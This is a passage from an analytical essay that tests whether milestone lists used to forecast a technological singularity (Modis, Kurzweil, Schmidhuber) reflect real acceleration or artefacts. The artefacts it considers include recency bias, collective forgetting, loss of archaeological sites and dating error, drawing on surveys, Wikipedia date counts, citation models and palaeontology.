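The days show the same problem. For a universe 15 billion years old, one day of the calendar represents about 41 million years. The set has fourteen entries between 570 million and 41 million years ago, each about 41 million years after the one before. These and the eleven entries from the final seconds make up 25 of the 47 entries, and each group is evenly spaced.

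Not all of the acceleration in Sagan's list comes from switching units. Between these stretches he gives nine entries, from early apes 18 million years ago to the first cities 12,000 years ago, and the gaps between them shrink from about 15 million years to 7,000 years. He gave each its own clock time instead of placing one in every hour or minute.

Sagan's format matters most at the end of his list, where one entry per second left him no room to divide the twentieth century. His only entry for the century, at year zero, combines the spread of science and technology, the means of human self-destruction and the first steps in planetary exploration. His list is therefore not evidence for or against Modis's decision to give the century three milestones.

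### How independent the sources are

Thirteen sources are stronger evidence than one only if their authors made their choices independently. The dates do differ between sets. Those for the use or control of fire range from 230,000 years ago in Burenhult's set to 1.3 million in Tobias's. Some differences look like mistakes. Heidmann's set dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while Tobias and Boyer date it to 5,000. The museum's set dates the appearance of anatomically modern humans to 15,000 years ago, while Tobias dates it to 110,000.

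The sets are also linked. Tobias's list is a chapter in the volume that came out of the UCLA symposium, so two of the thirteen sets come from the same book. Modis says that the first twelve influenced his own. Authors who describe the history of life also draw on the same fossils and geological periods. Their agreement about the Cambrian explosion shows that the event is well established in palaeontology, but does not show whether the transistor belongs on the same list.

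A reviewer pointed Modis to another list, by Richard Coren, with 13 "critical transitions". Modis fitted a logistic curve to it and got a midpoint around 1860, compared with 1990 for his own data. He called the agreement exceptionally good, but also fortuitous, because so few points usually give poor agreement. Coren's last two dates, for printing and digital computing, are counted back from 2140. Printing is 3.6 times as far back as computing when measured from that year, in line with the earlier steps, but ten times as far back when measured from 2000. Whether the end of the list looks smooth therefore depends on the reference year.

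Panov's list, which shares no sources with Modis's, is a better check. Korotayev found that at least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart in it, and that only one has more or less the same name and date in both. The two lists have very different events for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev took the similar equations for such different lists as a sign of a real regularity in evolution. But if the pattern holds when most of the events differ, it may come more from how people space their entries across a long history than from any particular events.

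### The list of 2025

In 2025, Modis restricted the study to human history, from the domestication of fire to AI, and added new data because most of the old sets stopped before the twentieth century. He kept Sagan's set, Boyer's and his own, which he now credits jointly to himself and Eric Schwartz, a professor of cognitive and neural systems. He then had ChatGPT produce 25 more milestones, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. The total came to 128 milestones. These sources would give fewer than 70 if counted as in 2002, with one milestone per date, so he probably counted many events separately that he had previously grouped.

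Four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, saw Modis's list, "tacitly approved" it, and suggested one or two additional milestones each. None of them compiled a list from scratch. This procedure can reveal missing events but is poor at revealing events that don't belong, since nobody had to rank or remove entries. In 2026, Modis wrote that world-renowned scientists had "corroborated" the inputs, which is a stronger claim than tacit approval can support.

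ChatGPT is not an independent source either. It was trained on texts that people wrote, presumably including many timelines like those Modis had used before. If those texts give too much space to recent events, its list of milestones probably does too. Modis checked and edited its answers, which allowed him to correct factual errors but also reintroduced his own judgement.

To test robustness, Modis repeated the analysis with only the 56 "major" milestones, those with at least two mentions in the data. This put the next milestone after AI at 2050 instead of 2052. The second analysis largely repeats the first, because the major milestones have several entries each and already dominate the dates in the full set. Modis gives this as the reason the results agree.

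Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact significantly. He dates AI, the newest entry, to 2023, about two years before he wrote. In an earlier update, he had expected the next milestone around 2033 and suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. By counting AI as that milestone, ten years earlier than he had expected, he raised the internet's calculated complexity by about a third.

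### Fourteen dates and the forgetting rule

The 2026 paper gives the fourteen milestones in their simplest form. The table shows the ratio of each milestone's age to the next one's, counting ages first from 2000, as Modis does, and then from 2026.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Ratio to the next, from 2000 | Ratio to the next, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
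| *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Earliest burial of the dead | 100,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Buddha, democracy, city states | 2,536 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Zero, decimals | 1,415 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Industrial revolution | 200 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
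| Modern physics | 97 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | – | 10.3 |
| AI, big data, social media | −23 | – | – |

The age falls from 700,000 years for fire to 51 years for nuclear energy in eleven steps. The average ratio between steps is the eleventh root of 700,000/51, or about 2.4. The equal-memory rule would also give a constant ratio. The individual ratios range from 1.8 to 4.0, with no clear trend.

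The newest entry doesn't fit a constant ratio between the ages of successive milestones. In 2000, the nuclear energy milestone was ten times as old as the internet milestone. By 2026, the internet milestone was old enough to fit, but it was ten times as old as the one for AI. On both dates, Modis's newest milestone was only a few years old, and he listed none from the decade or two before it, where a constant ratio would require at least one.

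Modis takes the wider recent gaps as a sign that change is starting to slow. But they would also appear if people remember the last few decades about equally well, as in the modified forgetting rule with a density of k/(a + s). Setting s to about 28 years reduces the ratio from 10.2 to 2.4. This is weak support for the modified rule, because adjusting a constant can always make one awkward point fit.

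### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

*The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, introduces his law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution inherently speeds up and that technology continues the process biology began. Kurzweil plots the time from each milestone to the next against the milestone's age, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line.

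Kurzweil responds to the charge that he chose the events to fit the line by adding a plot that combines fifteen lists by different compilers. The compilers used different criteria and sometimes gave different dates for the same event, which makes the line thicker. He argues that the trend is still clear, so it doesn't depend on his own selection.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but the plot's fifteen lists add less to Modis's evidence than fifteen independent lists would. Both collections include the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and Sagan's calendar. Kurzweil also plots Modis's canonical milestones, which Modis had derived from those same sources. When Korotayev re-analysed Kurzweil's work, he used this graph because he couldn't trace the data behind another.

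The form of the plot also tends to produce a sloping line. The time from an event to the next one on the list can't be longer than the event's age, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A list of 20 or 30 entries that includes both the Big Bang and the printing press will have only a few for each tenfold range of age. Its gaps must then be very long at the early end and short at the recent end, so the points will run roughly along the diagonal. Evenly spaced events would form a horizontal line instead, as Sagan's daily entries do, but a list that covered 15 billion years that way and still reached recorded history would need millions of events.

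Schmidhuber's objection that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries also applies to Modis's collection. Few of its compilers are historians, but nearly all of the material dates from the last quarter of the twentieth century. If fifteen compilers make independent errors, averaging their lists reduces the error to about a quarter. Averaging any number of lists does not reduce a bias that the compilers share from looking back from the same period.

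The recency bias objection is much stronger for recorded history than for the distant past. In Modis's appendix, 238 of the 283 entries are at least 100,000 years old, so historians of past ages couldn't have offered a rival selection. But every generation of historians has had the last few thousand years to choose from, and the final milestones, on which the forecasts depend, come from those years.

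### Modis's concession and his three replies

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that runaway growth always turns into an S-curve. In the same chapter, he conceded that forgetting alone could explain the pattern of his milestones.

Modis introduced the idea with an anecdote about a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook was. He then asked the same about the internet, the newest milestone on his own list. When Modis repeated the passage in 2025, the last entry in his table was "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which included something close to her suggestion.

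In 2025 he granted that there was "some truth" in this reasoning and gave three replies. He first argued that if one selects only a handful of the most important milestones in 700,000 years, their importance is likely to survive the passage of time. That is plausible for agriculture or writing, but we know only the milestones that survived, so we can't infer from them how many others disappeared.

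Modis's own lists suggest that older milestones are less secure than he assumes. His 2002 list of the 28 most important milestones since the Big Bang included ten between 700,000 years ago and the Renaissance. By 2025 he had dropped two of these, the differentiation of human DNA types (200,000 years ago) and techniques for starting fire (19,200 years ago). He had kept all five milestones from the Renaissance to the internet and added AI. The change of sources probably explains the losses better than forgetting does.

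The reply also deals only with important events that are missing. A list can contain too many recent entries just as easily because its author held recent events to a lower standard than older ones.

Modis's next argument concerns the six newest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, which largely determine his forecasts. He thinks it unlikely that people have forgotten anything of the utmost importance from the last 500 years. This reduces the problem of record loss for the forecasts, but not for the claim that change has accelerated since the domestication of fire, which depends on the older entries.

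It also leaves only five gaps between the six dates (287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years) to fit a curve with three adjustable constants. Three of the six milestones date from after 1945, including two from the last 35 years. The reply therefore makes the argument depend more on the entries most likely to have been judged too soon.

Modis's last reply doesn't answer the charge that recency bias makes the recent past look too full of milestones. He writes that people recognised the importance of most milestones instantly, and that of nuclear energy even before it arrived, so recent decades are unlikely to contain milestones that nobody has noticed yet. But overlooked milestones would make the recent past look too empty. His two examples of instant recognition are the internet and AI, whose importance over centuries nobody can check yet. The woman who wanted Facebook on the list had also recognised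 its importance instantly, and Modis didn't take that as evidence that she was right.

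## Surveys and text counts of what societies remember

Milestone lists come from a few dozen authors. Psychologists have put a similar question to thousands of students, and computer scientists have counted the dates in hundreds of thousands of encyclopedia articles. Their results show how sharply attention to past events declines as they get older, and we can use them to check the forgetting rules against data other than milestone lists.

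### Seven events for a seminar

The psychologist James Liu and an international group of colleagues have twice asked university students to name the most important events in world history, without giving them a list to choose from. *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures* (Liu, Goldstein-Hawes et al., 2005) covers six Asian and six Western samples. More than two thirds of the events and people these students named were from the past 100 years.

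Liu, Paez and colleagues (2009), in *Representing World History in the 21st Century*, repeated the survey with 1,582 students in twelve other countries between 2003 and 2006. They asked each student to imagine giving a seminar on world history and to name the seven events they would teach as most important. On average, 72 percent of the answers came from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and another 7 percent from the nineteenth. The share of answers from 1900 onward ranged from 62 percent in Russia to 96 percent in East Timor, which became a state only in 2002. The Second World War came first in ten of the twelve countries. Madoglou, Melista and Liaris-Hochhaus (2010) found that Greeks and Germans similarly focused on that war and the decades after it.

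Students in countries with long histories also named mostly recent events. The ten events that Indian students named most often included none from before 1900, and the Chinese top ten (eleven entries, because of a tie) included only three, the Industrial Revolution, colonisation and the Opium War. Liu and colleagues suggest that people remember the founding of their present state rather than of their civilisation, and most of today's states are less than 200 years old. Schooling can't explain all of the skew towards recent events, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 reached the top ten in nine countries and the Iraq War in eight, though both were too recent for most textbooks. Heavy news coverage wasn't enough to put an event in every country's top ten either, since the Asian tsunami of 2004 appeared only in the lists from India and Indonesia, which it had struck.

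We can compare these shares with the equal-memory rule, under which every doubling of age holds the same number of remembered events. The nineteenth century lay roughly 100 to 200 years before the survey, so its 7 percent is the share for one doubling. The remaining 21 percent, which includes any answers the researchers couldn't date, would plausibly fill three more doublings, back to about 1,600 years ago. But the 72 percent from the most recent century would need ten doublings, so the rule would have to hold for events as recent as five weeks before the survey. The students' answers were more concentrated in the last hundred years than the rule can easily explain.

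The respondents also made a different kind of list from Modis's. War and collective violence made up 48 percent of their answers, and other political events made up 27 percent. Agriculture, writing and printing did not reach the top ten anywhere. The survey is therefore good evidence of how people recall public events, but only indirect evidence of how a scientist picks turning points in the history of technology.

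### The last year of ten

James Pennebaker, Darío Páez and Jean-Claude Deschamps (2006) asked students about the most important events of the last 1,000, 100 and 10 years. According to Techio, Bobowik and colleagues in *Social representations of history, wars and politics*, three of the ten most important events of the last 1,000 years fell in the last century, and three of the ten most important of the last 100 years fell in the last decade. For the last ten years, at least four of the leading events had happened within a year of the survey. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) cites the same work for the finding that 60 percent of the events students named from the last 1,000 years happened in the last 300.

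The result for the ten-year period is the hardest to explain by real acceleration. If four of the ten events happened in the latest year, that year was six times as eventful as the average of the other nine. Technology and the world's population do not change enough in a decade to produce that difference. Unless the survey followed an exceptional year, the students must have favoured what had just happened.

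The four figures also have roughly the same shape. If the number of remembered events per year is proportional to 1/√age, the number of events younger than a given age is proportional to the square root of that age. The most recent tenth of any period then holds √0.1, or 32 percent, of its events. The table compares this rule with a steady rate and with a density of 1/(age + 34), the modified forgetting rule that reproduces Schmidhuber's date of 2040.

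| Period in the question | Most recent part | Share found | Steady rate | 1/√age | 1/(age + 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 300 years | 60% | 30% | 55% | 67% |
| 1,000 years | 100 years | 3 of 10 | 10% | 32% | 40% |
| 100 years | 10 years | 3 of 10 | 10% | 32% | 19% |
| 10 years | 1 year | At least 4 of 10 | 10% | 32% | 11% |

The modified rule works fairly well over 1,000 years and badly over ten. It treats events from the last few decades as almost equally memorable, whereas the students' attention had already dropped after a year. This counts against using a 34-year plateau to explain why Schmidhuber's list converges on 2040 instead of 2006. It doesn't rule out that explanation, because a top ten is a coarse measure and each question covered a different period. Someone asked about the last decade will name events that wouldn't occur to them in a survey of the millennium.

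The phrasing of the question may also help explain why three in ten is so far below the 72 percent in Liu and colleagues, since "the last 1,000 years" gives students a reason to think about the Middle Ages. The two figures are also calculated differently, because the 72 percent includes every mention of the Second World War, while a top ten includes the war only once.

### Recalling events and rating them

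Techio and colleagues then gave 1,179 students in Latin America, Spain, Portugal, Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde a prepared list of events and asked them to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. The researchers expected recent events to score higher, but this was only partly true. Students rated the Second World War above earlier wars and revolutions, but they didn't rate wars and political events above the Industrial Revolution. In the open survey of 2003 to 2006, the Industrial Revolution had appeared in only half of the top tens.

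The students in the two surveys came from mostly different countries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the skew in open surveys comes from salience, and that people judge older events more generously when they see them on a list. If so, Modis improved his method when he replaced a brainstorming session with published chronologies. But a prepared list can only help the events on it. Most of the events on this one came from the top tens of the earlier open surveys, although the researchers added some older ones that few students had thought of, such as the Thirty Years' War and the invention of printing.

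Personal experience may favour events from a person's youth as well as recent ones. The New Republic reported on a pair of studies by the psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen, who asked people to guess the age at which someone lives through the biggest public event of their life. In the first study, about 80 percent of respondents chose an age between 11 and 30, a quarter of an 80-year life. Koppel and Berntsen call this the youth bias. They asked about expectations and didn't have anyone compile a history. If the same bias affects milestone lists, though, a 60-year-old author will favour events from 30 to 49 years ago over those of the past year. Schmidhuber was between 11 and 30 from 1974 to 1993, when the World Wide Web began, although plenty of older and younger authors would have listed the web too.

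### Seventeen million dates

Students answer from memory in a few minutes, while encyclopedia editors can consult sources and take as long as they like, so the editors' accounts might be less skewed. Samoilenko and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia. They took the article on the history of each of the 193 United Nations member states, in up to 30 languages, along with every article it linked to. They extracted all four-digit numbers from 1000 to 2016, which gave them about 17 million dates from 773,121 articles. In 2011, Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues had already used mentions of years in digitised books to measure how much emphasis a period receives.

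Depending on the language, 60 to 80 percent of the dates fell after 1800, though those years make up about a fifth of the period covered. Very few fell before 1500. Mentions peaked around the Napoleonic Wars, the two world wars and the 2000s.

A density of 1/(age + s), with s in years, puts between 60 and 80 percent of dates after 1800 for any s from about half a year to 28 years. So Wikipedia is compatible with the equal-memory rule, while the square-root rule gives 46 percent, which is too low. But very different curves can put the same share of dates after 1800, so this agreement is only weak evidence about the curve's shape.

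Counting years also introduces errors in both directions. When three people checked a sample of 3,300 numbers, almost all the recent ones were years, but about a quarter of those assigned to the eleventh century were something else, such as heights or population counts. Correcting this error would make the share of very old dates even lower. But the count also leaves out phrases such as "the twelfth century" or "the 1180s", which writers often use for medieval events because nobody knows the exact year.

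The choice of articles matters more. A history of a modern state tends to dwell on how that state formed, and many of the 193 states are young. Samoilenko and colleagues accept that their subject explains part of the skew, and add that people may know more about the recent past. A count of dates can't distinguish this loss of older records from a preference for recent events.

Comparing the student surveys with Wikipedia can show whether the skew depends on living memory. Scholars of memory, following Jan Assmann, distinguish communicative memory, which people maintain by talking to one another, from cultural memory, which rests on texts, monuments and ceremonies. Communicative memory of historical events reaches back three or four generations. In the student surveys, the share of answers drops about tenfold at roughly that distance, from 72 percent for the most recent century to 7 percent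 for the one before. On Wikipedia, 20 to 40 percent of the dates are from before 1800, which is beyond the range of communicative memory. Written sources therefore keep attention on much older events, though not evenly across periods. This matters for milestone lists because their compilers also work mostly from written sources.

Factors other than age also determine what gets into the articles. Samoilenko and colleagues compared the dates in each country's history with the average timeline for all countries to find the periods that stand out. These were the thirteenth century for Mongolia, the rise of several dynasties for China, and colonisation and its end for most of Africa. Subtracting the average timeline also removes any recency bias that all the countries share, so the method can't measure that bias. But the results show that a region's history, old or recent, can be missing because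 it had little to do with Europe. All 30 languages in the study are native to Europe. A forgetting rule based on age alone would attribute this neglect to time.

### A fast and a slow phase

Surveys and date counts compare events of different ages at one moment, while researchers can use citations to follow the same items as they age. In 2019, Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed that attention to cultural products, from scientific papers to pop songs, fades quickly at first and then slowly. In *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*, Candia and Uzzi (2020) applied the model to physicists and inventors.

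In the model, all attention to a new paper starts in communicative memory. From there it disappears at a rate p and passes into cultural memory at a rate r. Once in cultural memory, it disappears at another rate, q, which is lower than the combined rate p + r at which attention leaves communicative memory. If N is the attention at the start and t is the number of years since publication, total attention is

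S(t) = N × e^(−(p+r)t) + N × r/(p + r − q) × (e^(−qt) − e^(−(p+r)t))

The first term is communicative memory, and the second is cultural memory, which starts at zero, grows while attention flows into it, and then slowly declines.

Candia and Uzzi fitted the formula to citations of physics papers published from 1950 to 1999 and of US patents granted from 1976 to 1995. They grouped items with similar citation totals because fame itself attracts citations. Cultural memory outweighed communicative memory after about nine years for papers and about five for patents. These periods are far shorter than the three or four generations in the Wikipedia study, although both studies use the term "communicative memory". Researchers stop discussing a paper long before a family stops talking about a war, so the nine-year figure cannot be applied to historical events.

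The formula can closely resemble the 1/age rule for a while. The table uses illustrative rates (p = 0.32, r = 0.02 and q = 0.03 per year), which put the crossover at nine years, as for physics papers. It scales both rules so that attention equals 100 at age 10.

| Age in years | Two-phase formula | 1/age rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 46 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
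| 160 | 0.7 | 6.3 |

With ordinary noise in the data, nobody could tell the two-phase formula from the 1/age rule between 10 and 40 years. After that the two curves separate quickly, because the fast phase is over and only exponential decay remains, here with a half-life of 23 years. At 160 years, the two-phase formula gives about a tenth as much attention as the 1/age rule.

The oldest papers in the analysis had at most 66 years to collect citations, and the oldest patents had 29. These records are too short to confirm a rule meant to span the 40,000 years of Schmidhuber's list. To keep following the 1/age rule, memory would need several further phases, each slower than the one before, and citation records cannot show whether such phases exist.

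Citations are also an imperfect measure of memory. Physicists who use quantum mechanics every day rarely cite the 1925 papers that founded it. The most-cited papers and patents held attention longer than others, which Candia and Uzzi attribute to a higher rate of transfer into cultural memory. Milestones are even more prominent, so a curve for average papers probably overstates how fast people forget milestones.

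In both communities, forgetting also became faster as the number of papers and patents grew. This link held in most of the statistical models, although for patents the year-to-year changes in forgetting were linked only to the previous year's growth. If the same is true of history in general, how much people remember of an event depends on when it happened as well as on its age. Using today's forgetting rates to estimate how many events have been forgotten since 1500 would then probably overestimate the loss.

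### What a skew can prove

None of these skews proves a bias by itself, because the true distribution of important events is unknown. Placing 72 percent of important events in little more than a century seems excessive, but that period included two world wars, nuclear weapons and the end of most colonial empires.

Repeating a survey at a later date is one way around this, as is comparing lists from different centuries. The French Revolution reached the top ten in eight of twelve samples in the 1990s round of Liu's surveys, but in three in the later round. The Industrial Revolution fell from eight to six, and wars from the recent past such as Vietnam and the Gulf War also lost ground. Neither revolution had become less important in the meantime. Liu and colleagues say that newer events, such as 11 September and the Iraq War, have displaced the older ones "at least temporarily". But the second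 round covered different countries, and students in East Timor or Ukraine might not have named the French Revolution in 1995 either. Repeating the survey in the original twelve countries would separate the effect of time from the effect of place.

### Milestones from a chatbot

The same approach would work for language models such as ChatGPT, which supplied some of Modis's milestones. If the text they learn from resembles the Wikipedia articles above, most of the dates in it are from the last two centuries. But that doesn't measure the bias in their answers, which depends heavily on the request. A chatbot asked for milestones since the domestication of fire may well follow the standard textbook timeline, including agriculture and writing, rather than concentrate on recent wars as the students did.

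Chatbots, unlike people, learn from text that stops at a fixed date. That text contains nothing about later events and relatively little about the months just before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A chatbot's lists could therefore have too few very recent entries and too many from a few years earlier. One could test this by putting Pennebaker's three questions, about the last 1,000, 100 and 10 years, to several models whose training data end in different years. If models with later cutoffs list later events and drop the older ones, the crowding comes from the text the models learned from.

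## Loss and blurring of the older physical record

Most of the time that milestone lists cover predates writing. Evidence of the first farmers or the first burials comes from sites, tools, bones and sediments, which decay, wash away or disappear under later deposits. Older remains are also often harder to date. Either effect could concentrate a list's entries near the present, even if its author remembered everything and did not favour recent events. Archaeologists and palaeontologists have both tried to measure the loss.

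### Volcanoes as a yardstick

Working out how many old sites have disappeared requires knowing how many there once were. Nobody knows that for campsites or villages, but volcanoes leave two records. An eruption covers the land with ash and lava, which gradually erode or get buried. A large eruption also sends sulphur into the atmosphere, some of which settles on the polar ice sheets and stays in the layers of snow that fell at the time.

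Contreras and Codding's *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction* describes a 2009 study in which the archaeologist Todd Surovell and his colleagues compared a database of radiocarbon dates for volcanic deposits on land with a record of eruptions from ice cores, which erosion on land doesn't affect. (Radiocarbon dating estimates the age of organic remains from the decay of carbon-14.) If the dated deposits become scarcer with age but the ice cores show that volcanoes kept erupting, the shortfall indicates how much of the record on land has disappeared.

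Capuzzo, Zanon and colleagues (2018), in *Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe*, give the resulting formula:

n(t) = 5.726442 × 10^6 × (t + 2176.4)^−1.3925309

Here t is the age in years and n(t) is the expected relative number of deposits of that age, so only the ratios between values matter. The formula gives 129 for new deposits, 76 for those 1,000 years old and 11.7 for those 10,000 years old. If all new deposits count as surviving, about 59 percent last 1,000 years and 9 percent last 10,000 years.

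Archaeologists can correct a count of sites for loss by dividing it by the share expected to survive. Suppose a region has 20 known sites from a century around 10,000 years ago and 150 from a century around 1,000 years ago. The raw counts suggest that activity grew more than sevenfold. The corrected counts are about 220 and 254, an increase of only 15 percent.

Bluhm and Surovell later built a second curve from radiocarbon dates for non-volcanic sediments. Surovell (2026) gives this curve as 8589.83 × (t + 1020.62)^−1.198 in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*. The table shows both curves applied to the same two counts.

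| Age of sites | Known sites | Surviving share, 2009 curve | Estimated original number | Surviving share, revised curve | Estimated original number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 20 | 9.1% | 220 | 5.8% | 346 |
| 1,000 years | 150 | 59% | 254 | 44% | 340 |

The curves have similar shapes, but the revised one shows a small decrease instead of the small increase. Nearly all of the sevenfold growth disappears in both, and neither is precise enough to show whether any remains.

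Ice cores may also under-record older eruptions. *A 110,000-Yr Record of Explosive Volcanism from the GISP2 (Greenland) Ice Core* (Zielinski, Mayewski and colleagues, 1996) reports about 850 volcanic signals, of which 700 are more than 9,000 years old. That averages one signal every 60 years over the past 9,000 years and one every 144 years before that. Volcanoes may have become more active, but ice layers also get thinner with depth, so a sample of the same thickness covers more years and a small eruption is easier to miss. If the ice record has lost old eruptions too, comparing it with deposits on land will underestimate how many eruptions are missing from the land record.

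The same core shows how incomplete a list of known eruptions can be. *Record of Volcanism Since 7000 B.C. from the GISP2 Greenland Ice Core* matches 85 percent of the signals from the last 2,000 years to documented eruptions, but only about 30 percent of those from 7000 to 1 BC. Sulphur deposits at least as large as those from the largest known historical eruptions were three times as common between 7000 and 5000 BC as in the last two millennia. If the same match rates applied to these deposits, a list of documented eruptions would include about the same number from each period and hide the threefold decline. Nobody can check milestone lists this way because they have no equivalent of the ice core.

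### How much crowding site loss could cause

At ages of many thousands of years, the loss curves come close to the equal-memory rule, under which every doubling of age contributes the same number of events. Each doubling covers twice as many years as the next younger one, so if people created sites at a steady rate, it would begin with twice as many sites. A smaller share of those sites survives, which nearly cancels the difference. Each older doubling has about 13 percent fewer surviving sites than the next younger one under the revised curve, and about 24 percent fewer under the 2009 curve. If milestones disappeared at the same rate as sites, decay and erosion alone could produce much of the crowding in the early part of a list.

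The loss curves explain much less of the crowding in the last few centuries. They flatten out at ages well below 1,000 or 2,000 years, since little has yet had time to disappear. The equal-memory rule leaves five times as many events per year at an age of 100 years as at 500, whereas the loss curves leave only 1.25 to 1.4 times as many. Someone who mistook the surviving sites for real growth and extended the curves would see them become infinite about 1,000 or 2,200 years from now, long after Schmidhuber's convergence date of 2040. So site loss may help explain the entries for early migrations and agriculture, but it doesn't explain the apparent convergence in 2040.

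Archaeologists face a similar problem when they estimate a region's past population from its number of radiocarbon dates. In a simulation by Surovell, a group of 100 people colonises a continent, grows for several centuries and then stops growing, but in the surviving record the population seems to keep rising slowly. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* deals with this by using the loss curve, the pattern of dates that a constant population would have left behind, as its null model. It treats the number of dates as evidence of growth only where that number departs from the curve.

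Surovell's simulation also shows why the earliest example of something is hard to find. The simulated colonists arrive 13,500 years ago, but the oldest dated site is typically 486 years younger than their arrival when 30 sites are dated, and still 179 years younger when 500 are. The early population was small, and its sites have had the longest time to disappear.

Many milestones are first appearances of this kind, including the earliest burials and rock art on Modis's list, which he dates to 100,000 and 40,000 years before 2000. But dates that are too young don't necessarily create a false acceleration. If both dates are 20 percent too young, the true ages are 125,000 and 50,000 years, and the burials are still 2.5 times as old as the rock art. If the burial date is too young by a larger percentage than the rock art date, the list makes the early milestones look closer together than they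 were, which is the opposite of what the critics suspect.

### One curve for the whole world

A global average is a poor guide to any particular valley, because one place may lose its old land surfaces to a river while another keeps them exposed for the whole of human history. Surovell and his colleagues recognised this and offered their correction only as a first approximation. Many later researchers have nonetheless applied it without showing that it suits their region, as Contreras and Codding complain.

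Surveys of the Coso Basin in the western United States had found few sites from the early Holocene, the first few thousand years after the last ice age, which suggested that few people lived there then. But Eerkens and colleagues found that land old enough to hold such sites was scarce, and that the sites occurred throughout their study area wherever old land surfaces lay at or near the ground surface.

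Contreras and Codding then simulated two populations, one constant and one growing, each on a stable and an active landscape. They drew 1,000 dates from each of the four combinations and tried to recover the original population. A local correction based on the ages of land surfaces came closer than the uncorrected dates in all four cases. The volcanic correction did as well as the local one for a few periods and worse for many more. No method did well for a constant population on an active landscape, because so little old ground remained that there were hardly any early dates to correct.

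Dividing by a small surviving share also magnifies chance variation. At 40,000 years, the age of the oldest entry on Schmidhuber's list, the two curves put survival at 1.6 and 1.2 percent, so one extra find adds 60 to 80 sites to the estimate. The archaeologist Williams judged the corrected values unrealistic for ages above 25,000 years. The correction can also make early populations look larger than those of 500 years ago. Contreras and Meadows (2014) doubt that removing the bias would be enough, because real changes in population would still be hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

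Some researchers have used the curve to argue that loss hardly affects their data. Capuzzo and colleagues compared radiocarbon dates from southern and central Europe between 1800 and 800 BC with the 2009 formula, and concluded that loss had not significantly affected their data because the two trends differed widely. The formula predicts about 29 percent more surviving material at the end of that period than at the beginning. A different trend shows that something besides loss shaped the data, but loss could still have hidden an earlier population peak or exaggerated later growth.

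It is safer to report results with and without a correction for lost sites. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* analyses both corrected and uncorrected dates to make sure that the correction alone doesn't produce the result. An author of a milestone list can't easily do the same, because a correction can estimate that 200 campsites are missing, but not whether people at one of them invented something important.

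### The pull of the Recent

The number of known kinds of marine animals rises steeply through the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years, but palaeontologists suspect that some of that rise comes from the way researchers count.

Palaeontologists usually treat a genus (a group of closely related species) as present in every period between its oldest and youngest known occurrence, even if some of those periods have no fossils of it. The youngest occurrence of a living genus is today, because biologists can observe it directly. Suppose the only fossil of a clam genus is 40 million years old. If the genus still lives off the coast of Australia, it counts as present for the whole 40 million years. If it died out a million years ago without leaving another fossil, it counts only in the period of that fossil. Since recent periods contain more genera that are still alive, the method makes those periods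 look richer in genera. This effect is called the pull of the Recent, and some palaeontologists attributed up to half of the Cenozoic increase in marine genera to it.

In 2003 David Jablonski and four colleagues tested the idea on bivalves, the group that includes clams, mussels and oysters. If living bivalves also turn up as fossils from the last five million years or so, their presence today hardly extends their known time range. The researchers found 906 of the 958 living genera and subgenera with a fossil record, or about 95 percent, in that interval. Leaving out the living animals made almost no difference to the rise in bivalve diversity.

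An earlier version of the database had put the effect at about 47 percent for the same group. Most of the difference arose because palaeontologists had filed many fossil species under old, broadly defined genera, while biologists had moved their living relatives into narrower ones. A genus could therefore seem to have no recent fossils even when museums already had them. Correcting the species assignments reduced the missing share to 9 percent. The researchers also added 144 living groups whose fossils were missing from the database, and scientists had described 120 of those groups before 1969.

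Young rocks might still be easier to search than old ones, so Jablonski and his colleagues tried a similar test on the last stage of the Cretaceous, about 66 to 72 million years ago. Of 135 bivalve groups known from both before and after that stage, 13 percent had no recorded fossils from it, plus or minus 6 percentage points. For sea urchins and their relatives, the figure was 11 percent, plus or minus 10 points. Both figures are somewhat higher than 5 percent, but far too low to account for the rise in diversity.

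Bivalves are a favourable case because they have hard shells and experts have studied them closely. The missing groups tended to be small, fragile or from deep water, so the effect may be greater for animals that fossilise poorly. The effect also concerns the number of groups alive at one time, not the dates of single events, so it doesn't directly explain the gaps on a milestone list. Still, a plausible bias suspected of causing half of a trend caused about a twentieth of it in the group where researchers could measure it. The bias in milestone lists could be similarly small or very large, and we can't determine its size from a good argument that it exists.

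### When close events merge

Even if every old event left a trace, an author could only list separately the ones they can tell apart. Suppose the dating error is always 10 percent of an event's age, and two events merge unless the older is at least 1.1 times as old as the younger. Starting from an event of age a, the next ones that an author can distinguish have ages of 1.1a, 1.21a, 1.331a and so on. The age doubles after

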